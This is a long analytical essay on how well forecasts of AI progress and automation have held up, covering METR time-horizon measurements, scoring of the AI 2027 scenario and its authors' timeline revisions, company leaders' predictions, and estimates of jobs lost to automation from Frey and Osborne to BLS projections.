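When a model succeeds on most of even the longest tasks, its fitted curve crosses 50% at a length beyond any task tested, and small differences in its success rate move that crossing a long way. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at 24 hours. If the model succeeds on 75% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the crossing moves to 113 hours. With 20 tasks of that length, one task could account for the difference. METR fits its curves to many more points, so they are less sensitive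 than this, but the same effect explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more near saturation. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. A forecasting question on whether any model had passed 14 hours would have resolved "yes" in late February and "no" two weeks later.

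Longer tasks would solve the statistical problem but may not measure the same thing as shorter ones. METR wants tasks that nobody can easily split up. Counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could each read a page or so and finish in about a minute, so it is not really a ten-hour task. Cotra argues that most projects lasting months can be divided in a similar way, if less neatly. A model that reliably completes two-week tasks might then manage much longer projects by breaking them into parts, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. However, Cotra expects splitting up a large project well to be a long and difficult task itself.

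### The November 2026 suite

METR released an updated task suite on 20 November, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The accompanying article, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

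The models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and mathematics. A forecast that extrapolates the time horizon therefore applies to checkable tasks and may be much too optimistic about the rest of a researcher's job.

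Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar criticism using data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. He estimated METR-style 80% horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as in work at Google.

Part of this gap may come from requests that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of real requests were too vague or impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. But a constant share of bad requests should not slow the horizon's growth much, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This slow growth is a stronger reason than the gap to doubt that the benchmark trend carries over to ordinary research work, although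 five months at one company is a short record.

### How firm are the level and the trend?

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

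The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is twice what it should be, horizons of one, two and four hours become two, four and eight, but still double at the same rate. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts forecast dates by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel. Suppose the true horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months. If METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for eight-hour tasks, the horizon will seem to rise to 16 hours, doubling every three months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause an error of this type. Many of the times for long tasks are expert guesses, which could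 also cause one.

METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took a much smaller improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method did. The horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

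They did not test the doubling time and explicitly left the exponential trend unchallenged, so their work supports the trend less directly than ErnestScribbler's does. They also warn that the rise in difficulty with task length may flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day. If it flattens, horizons could rise sharply with little real progress, and if it steepens, they could stall while models keep improving.

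### Scoring the year-end forecasts

Cotra's January forecast can now be scored only roughly, because METR has changed its set of tasks since then. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the forecast's 60% range, which suggests that the median of 24 hours was too low and that the 118-day trend, which gave 43 hours, was close. But METR's previous change of tasks moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%. A shift of that size would turn 40 hours into either 26, close to Cotra's median, or 62, well above the range.

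The year is also not over. GPT-6 Astra was already available in September, and if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in mid-September would grow to nearly 80 hours by the end of December. Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours could still prove too high, which would mean the January forecast was too low and the revision overcorrected.

The panel's forecasts are easier to score. An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% horizon, so three or four hours was well within the old suite's range. The panel was also forecasting the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, so the answer can only rise unless METR revises the figure for Mythos. The public's median is already too low, and at the November pace the 80% horizon would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times what the experts and superforecasters predicted.

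## The AI 2027 scenario and other published AI timelines

Forecasters have used METR's trend in task length to predict when AI will take over the work of improving AI. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company's AI does all of the company's coding by early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at almost everything, by the end of that year. The writers drew on past trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again.

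### A story with numbers in it

Many of the scenario's claims are numerical forecasts for specific dates, covering benchmark scores, computing power, AI companies' revenue, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up AI research, and public concern about AI. Others describe developments, such as how far ahead of its rivals the leading company would be.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings of the title "AI 2027". When they published the scenario, 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median differ when a milestone could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is then 2027 and the median 2029.

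A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of coming true, all ten will come true only 11% of the time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Comparing the pace of events with the story is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole story comes true.

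A separate timeline model supported the scenario. It extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length at which AI could replace a company's programmers, and adjusted for the gap between benchmarks and real work and for AI speeding up research. The model's median date for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028. Lifland suspected that the model contained undiscovered mistakes and used 2030 instead.

### Two-thirds of the predicted pace

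Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast each predicted quantity was moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of 50%, progress takes twice as long as in the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

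Dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by the pace of real progress relative to the scenario gives a new date for that milestone. The scenario begins in April 2025, and its AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months after the start.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
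| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the first date by almost a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, before counting AI's help with research, actual progress would be slower than the 65% row implies, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

There were also large differences behind the average. Revenue was at about 80% of the predicted level and has since overtaken the scenario, while AI's speed-up of AI research was at only 17%. Part of that miss came from a bad starting value. The scenario's writers lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping programmers in early 2025 after a later METR study. Most of the predicted events happened on schedule, but the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals instead of the predicted three to nine.

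Outside reviewers have reached quite different verdicts because they counted different things. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, measured delay in months and found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. A one-month delay over the first five or six months means that progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace, although the reviewer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

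Naam instead compared the scenario with real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI in the scenario could complete tasks 111 times as long as those it completed at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google, a gap of nearly seven doublings. Vague or impossible requests exaggerate the gap, but someone who cares about useful work has reason to grade the scenario more harshly than its writers did.

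### Later dates, then earlier ones

After publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland first moved their medians later. In December 2025 they replaced the old timeline model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how computing power, research staff and AI assistance combine to produce progress. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's median for this was early 2032, two years later than the 2030 date for the superhuman coder, even though that milestone is somewhat harder.

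| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Because of METR's new tasks and new models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

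A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. The longest published 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. At a constant doubling time, the wait would be:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 66 months | 48 months |
| One working year | 57 months | 42 months |

The two revisions together remove two years, and the doubling time accounts for most of that. Even the shortest wait ends in October 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. The remaining difference comes mainly from the model's assumption that doublings will get faster, which no one can check against past data with much confidence.

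By August the group had lost some faith in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite number would do. They preferred to extrapolate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. If this speed-up is U today and would be U* with an automated coder, and if U − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

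D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 with an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. Those put the automated coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. The result is very sensitive to today's speed-up. Anthropic's employees had put their own speed-up at 4 on average, and the trend in their answers, after a correction, implied a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives May 2027. A speed-up of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, with a 5-month doubling time gives spring 2030.

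### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A single report then abruptly changed the forecasts. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

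Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

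METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

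*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) worked out what the estimate would imply for Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. Only the methods had sped up, so they would have to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. A two- to three-fold acceleration then requires four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the labour required to around ten times as much.

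Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. But such reports are weak evidence, since programmers in a 2025 METR study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Kwa (2026), in a METR note that some colleagues disagreed with, instead used data on merged code. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

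### A 4% event

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would exist before 2028.

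They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In the scenario, AI reaches that level five months later. Nineteen months had passed since publication, so this is about 126% of the scenario's pace, compared with 75% for the scenario's quantities as a whole. AI's effect on research had been one of the scenario's worst predictions in February, but by November a closely related measure was ahead of schedule.

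The AI Futures Model did not predict this. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the most aggressive forecast in the August version, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. His median for programmers' speed-up was 2 in August and would have risen to only about 2.5 in three months. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, the forecast was too low by a factor of four, even though that figure covers all research work and AI helps most with coding.

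Lifland and colleagues tested changes to the model's settings and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations involves how AI affects coding when it is close to the automated-coder level. They also calculated that each additional point on the capabilities index must recently have raised AI's contribution by a larger factor than the point before. The August method had assumed that growth would stay steadily exponential for some time, so its forecast would have been too low even with a good estimate of the current speed-up.

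Their new dates come from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. Fewer than one in 25 of the August model's runs under Kokotajlo's settings showed such a speed-up, so this method relies on extreme runs of a model that had just failed. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast became later. The other methods are only partly independent because they rely heavily on data from one company over about a year.

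It is also uncertain whether the event given a 4% probability happened, because an estimate based on redacted evidence does not resolve a forecast the way a published benchmark score does. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR would not find surprising, and AI accounts for 80% of the change, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2. In that case, the August forecast would have been reasonable.

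Lifland's record illustrates how hard it is to correct for a faulty model. He had chosen a date later than the model's original December 2028 to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, he expected an AI more advanced than the superhuman coder in 2027. If the later forecast is right, the original model's mistakes had made its date too late.

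### One change of slope per company

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration is a delayed version of OpenAI's earlier one. The Epoch AI index of the best available models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's models drove that change, and Anthropic's similar one in late 2025 appears in both the public index and the internal one. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough, so they may not be needed to explain an identical change a year later.

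Anthropic had been selling models that reason at length since February 2025, well before its trend changed, so this account works only if Anthropic greatly expanded its reinforcement learning some months after introducing reasoning. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it, and METR's team saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't see.

The shape of the curve is also open to interpretation. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's index rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who replotted METR's chart found that the data fit a one-time jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not this combination. A jump from one unusually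 large model would raise forecasts by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope would raise them more for each later year.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but raises two more objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The first is that although METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, the compute that researchers use for experiments may have contributed. The second is that even if AI soon automates AI research, Anthropic's data can't show how quickly this would lead to AI that outperforms experts in other fields, where progress may depend on collecting new data.

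Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people were updating late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this pace of progress. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier within two weeks of the METR report, but they were all reacting to that report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

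The next year should help distinguish between the explanations. If each company gets one lasting increase from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's index should keep rising at about its present rate. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the index should start rising faster again. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation of that feedback, AI reaches superintelligence within a year.

### Dates from company leaders

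AI companies have often predicted earlier dates than outside forecasters, and their predictions are harder to score. In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, but he did not specify whose code. The prediction was clearly wrong about all the world's code. Even if it covered only Anthropic's code, the available evidence does not show that it came true on time. According to gentic.news, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, which may still have been short of 90% and was eight months after the deadline.

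He was right about the direction, and roughly right about the level at a company that builds coding tools. Todd found that events that leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months, so he would count this as a small error. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of programming work it does, because programmers also decide what to build and check the results, and AI can write far more lines than anyone needs.

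Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can't be scored yet. Amodei's definition includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and carrying out tasks that take days or weeks without supervision. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, restated it in a falsifiable form, and argued that it was unlikely to come true. He wished the company had also published intermediate predictions, which would have shown earlier whether it was on course. A generous scorer could point to AI's results in mathematics, and a stricter one to its poor results at designing useful evaluations.

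Greenblatt has since found that his own forecasts underestimated AI on some programming tasks. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as those in METR's suite when the results were cheap and easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that the true ratio was around 20, and possibly well over 100.

A company raising money has a reason to predict rapid progress. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI development, and short timelines make the case for one more urgent. Anthropic can also have reasons to describe progress cautiously. Its safety policy counts a doubling of the pace of progress as "dramatic acceleration" if the doubling is plausibly due to AI. In August 2026 it told the public that AI had made research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026)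 reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met that threshold. The main measurement has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to settle whether the pace has doubled, so the answer depends largely on who chooses the wording.

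## Forecasts of jobs lost to automation

How many people lose their jobs to AI depends on what it can do, how many employers adopt it, and how many people they still need afterwards, so even a perfect forecast of AI capability would not be enough to predict job losses. The most quoted number on the subject, that 47% of American jobs are at high risk, concerns only what machines could do, but people often treat it as a forecast of job losses.

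### Where the 47% came from

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how many American jobs computers and robots could take over. It used O*NET, a US database of the tasks and skills involved in each occupation, and covered 702 occupations, which together accounted for about 138 million jobs.

They read the descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers and labeled each one 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, report that 37 of the 70 received a 1.

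Frey and Osborne then took nine O*NET scores for abilities and working conditions that they expected to be difficult for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. A statistical classifier learned how these scores related to the 70 labels and gave every occupation a probability of being automatable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Here f is a flexible function of the nine scores. An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of 2 gives 88%. Finally, they counted the jobs in occupations with a probability above 70%. These made up 47% of employment, or about 65 million jobs.

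To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this 100 times with different halves. It gave an occupation labelled 1 a higher probability than one labelled 0 about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct.

Coelli and Borland doubt that many of the occupations labelled fully automatable really were. The group gave that label to accountants and auditors, although their work includes interpreting records and interviewing staff. By judging whether jobs could be automated "given enough data", the group also left out the work of collecting the data, which is a large part of many skilled jobs.

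The classifier's output sometimes contradicted the labels. According to the American Action Forum, the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne intended the classifier to correct mistaken labels, but nobody could tell whether the label or the correction was wrong because there were no real outcomes to check against.

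The cutoff is also arbitrary, since it counts every job in an occupation at 71% and none in an occupation at 69%. Weighting each job by its occupation's probability would avoid this. The published shares of jobs in the high, medium and low bands put the weighted total between 39% and 70%, so the cutoff did not necessarily make the figure too high.

### How an estimate became a forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They estimated what would be technically possible to automate over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether employers automate. But they also wrote that occupations with high probabilities of automation were likely to be replaced "relatively soon", which sounds like a forecast.

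Many readers took the figure as a prediction. The New Statesman called it one and counted almost 12,000 citations, including some by the Bank of England and the World Bank. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, described it as predicted job loss and pointed out that the loss had not happened. Fortune (2023) said it had laid the foundation for the current fear of AI's effects on society.

In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel described the study as forecasting a 47% fall in the number of jobs over 20 years. That would mean losing about 27% of jobs each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, which held 9% of jobs, shrank by at least 25% a decade.

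### Why another method gave 9%

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn started with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and kept their 70% cutoff, but found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They argued that people with the same job title often do different work, so they used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then used the relationship to calculate a new probability for each worker.

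Two examples help explain the gap. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% probability, but only 4% work that way.

The share of workers above the cutoff can fall fivefold without the average job becoming five times safer. Suppose half of all workers have a 90% probability of automation and the other half have a 10% probability. The average is 50%, and half the workers are above the cutoff. If a new method moves the two groups to 65% and 35%, the average is still 50%, but nobody is above the cutoff. Arntz and colleagues' probabilities did move towards the middle in this way. Part of that shift may come from their data, because the survey recorded occupations only in broad groups and they had to match each worker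 to several possible probabilities.

The 9% estimate also depends on the original 70 labels, so it does not independently check them. A later OECD estimate was similar, at 10% for the United States and 14% on average across countries. Axios' *A respite from the robots (but a retraining emergency)* (2018) reported the American figure as jobs "at high risk of vanishing", although Arntz and colleagues had warned against reading such estimates as job losses. They expected employers to adopt technology slowly, workers to switch to other tasks, and new technology to create some jobs.

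### What happened to the jobs at risk

The OECD compared the risk ratings for 2012 with employment in 21 countries up to 2019. Employment grew in every country, and countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower growth. Within countries, however, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones, so the ratings had some value for ranking occupations.

The relationship was weaker in the United States. ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk of automation and its job losses from 2013 to 2021, so risk accounted for about 7% of the differences in job losses between occupations. Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, whom ITIF lists as the occupation most at risk, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the least at risk.

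In a fairer test, Coelli and Borland asked whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities improved on the usual economic method of classifying jobs by how routine they are. They found that the probabilities added nothing to that method for American employment from 2013 to 2018.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, extended the comparison to 2024. From 2019, occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as high or medium risk did worse than low-risk ones, but wages rose in all three groups. They also used a newer measure of exposure, based on what people ask Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to do, and found that occupations with high scores gained jobs and had rising wages. The data end before AI agents could do a day's programming work, so they cannot show how such agents have affected employment.

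The newer measure also casts doubt on Frey and Osborne's ranking. Writing, editing and programming score highly on it, although Frey and Osborne considered many such jobs relatively safe. They expected creativity to protect scientists such as mathematicians, but years later AI began proving famous conjectures. Their estimate may have been too low for some kinds of office work, even though people who read it as a forecast expected far too many job losses.

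### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Handel quotes a paper in a leading radiology publication that suggested there might be "no specialty called radiology" in a few years.

The number of American radiologists working mainly in patient care rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, while their share of all doctors working mainly in patient care fell from 4.35% to 4.26%. If the share had held steady, there would have been about 800 more radiologists in 2019, so even if AI caused the entire decline, its effect was small. The share had also begun to fall before Hinton made his prediction.

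Demand for radiologists remained strong after that. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in radiology and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. By then regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used many such tools and had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

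Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defence is reasonable for image analysis, since many studies have found that AI matches or beats radiologists at particular readings. But his advice to stop training radiologists was about jobs, and it was wrong, because a hospital that followed it in 2016 would have been short of staff ten years later.

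### From exposure to employment

Radiologists do more than read scans, and an ageing population needs more of them. An occupation can therefore be highly exposed to AI and still grow. Suppose AI can do the tasks that take up 40% of the working time in an occupation, and half of employers use it for all of those tasks. The same amount of work then needs 20% fewer hours. What happens to employment depends on how much more of the service people buy, perhaps because it has become cheaper:

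| Increase in demand | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −20% |
| 10% | −12% |
| 25% | None |
| 40% | +12% |

Exposure, adoption and employment need separate forecasts because each is checked against different evidence. Tests can show whether AI is able to do a task, surveys can show how many employers use it, and payroll records can show how many people they employ. In this example, a forecaster could be exactly right about exposure and adoption and still be wrong about whether employment will rise or fall.

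Warehouses show how much demand can matter. Robots became more common in them after 2008, and BLS expected the number of labourers and handlers of freight and stock to fall by 0.8% by 2018. The number instead rose by 27.5%, probably helped by the growth of online shopping.

### The official projections

BLS regularly projects employment in hundreds of occupations ten years ahead and later publishes evaluations comparing its projections with a baseline forecast in which every occupation keeps the same share of total employment. The last column below shows how much smaller BLS's errors in those shares were than the baseline's, across detailed occupations.

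| Period | Direction correct | Projected growth | Actual growth | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 78% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 7% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributes the first miss to the long recovery from the 2007–09 recession. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22 cites low unemployment and a labour force that grew faster than expected. According to the evaluation for 2014–24, growth was about twice the projected rate, partly because of the recoveries from the recession and the pandemic. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data. The decision is understandable, but leaving out an abnormal year makes a forecasting record look better.

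BLS predicted the direction of change correctly 86% of the time, but someone who predicted growth for all 22 major occupational groups would have been right 82% of the time, because 18 of them grew between 2014 and 2024. It is more informative to compare BLS with a forecaster who assumed that the mix of jobs would never change. BLS was only slightly more accurate, even after detailed research on industries and technology.

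*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) often predicts the direction of change correctly but has underestimated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%.

Handel's article allows a closer look at 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Together they grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, very close to the projected 7.8%, but large errors had cancelled out:

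| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |

Even the steepest falls in employment are poor evidence of automation. BLS researchers attribute the loss of programming jobs mostly to companies moving work abroad, and the decline in telemarketing mostly to caller ID and do-not-call lists. The number of interpreters and translators grew by half while machine translation improved greatly.

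The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest projections, in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), show total employment growing by 3.1%, from 170.0 million to 175.2 million jobs. The bureau expects office and administrative support to shrink by 3.9%, or about 762,000 jobs. The bureau's forecasting record suggests that this decline, if it comes, could easily be two or three times as large.

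### Half of entry-level office jobs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects far greater disruption. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. That period runs until May 2030, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

The forecast will be hard to score even then, because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability. Five more years of low unemployment would count heavily against him if he meant an 80% chance, but only slightly if he meant 20%. "Entry-level" and "white-collar" also have no agreed boundaries. A usable question would be whether employment in a specified list of occupations, among workers in a set age range such as 22 to 27, will fall below half its May 2025 level by May 2030.

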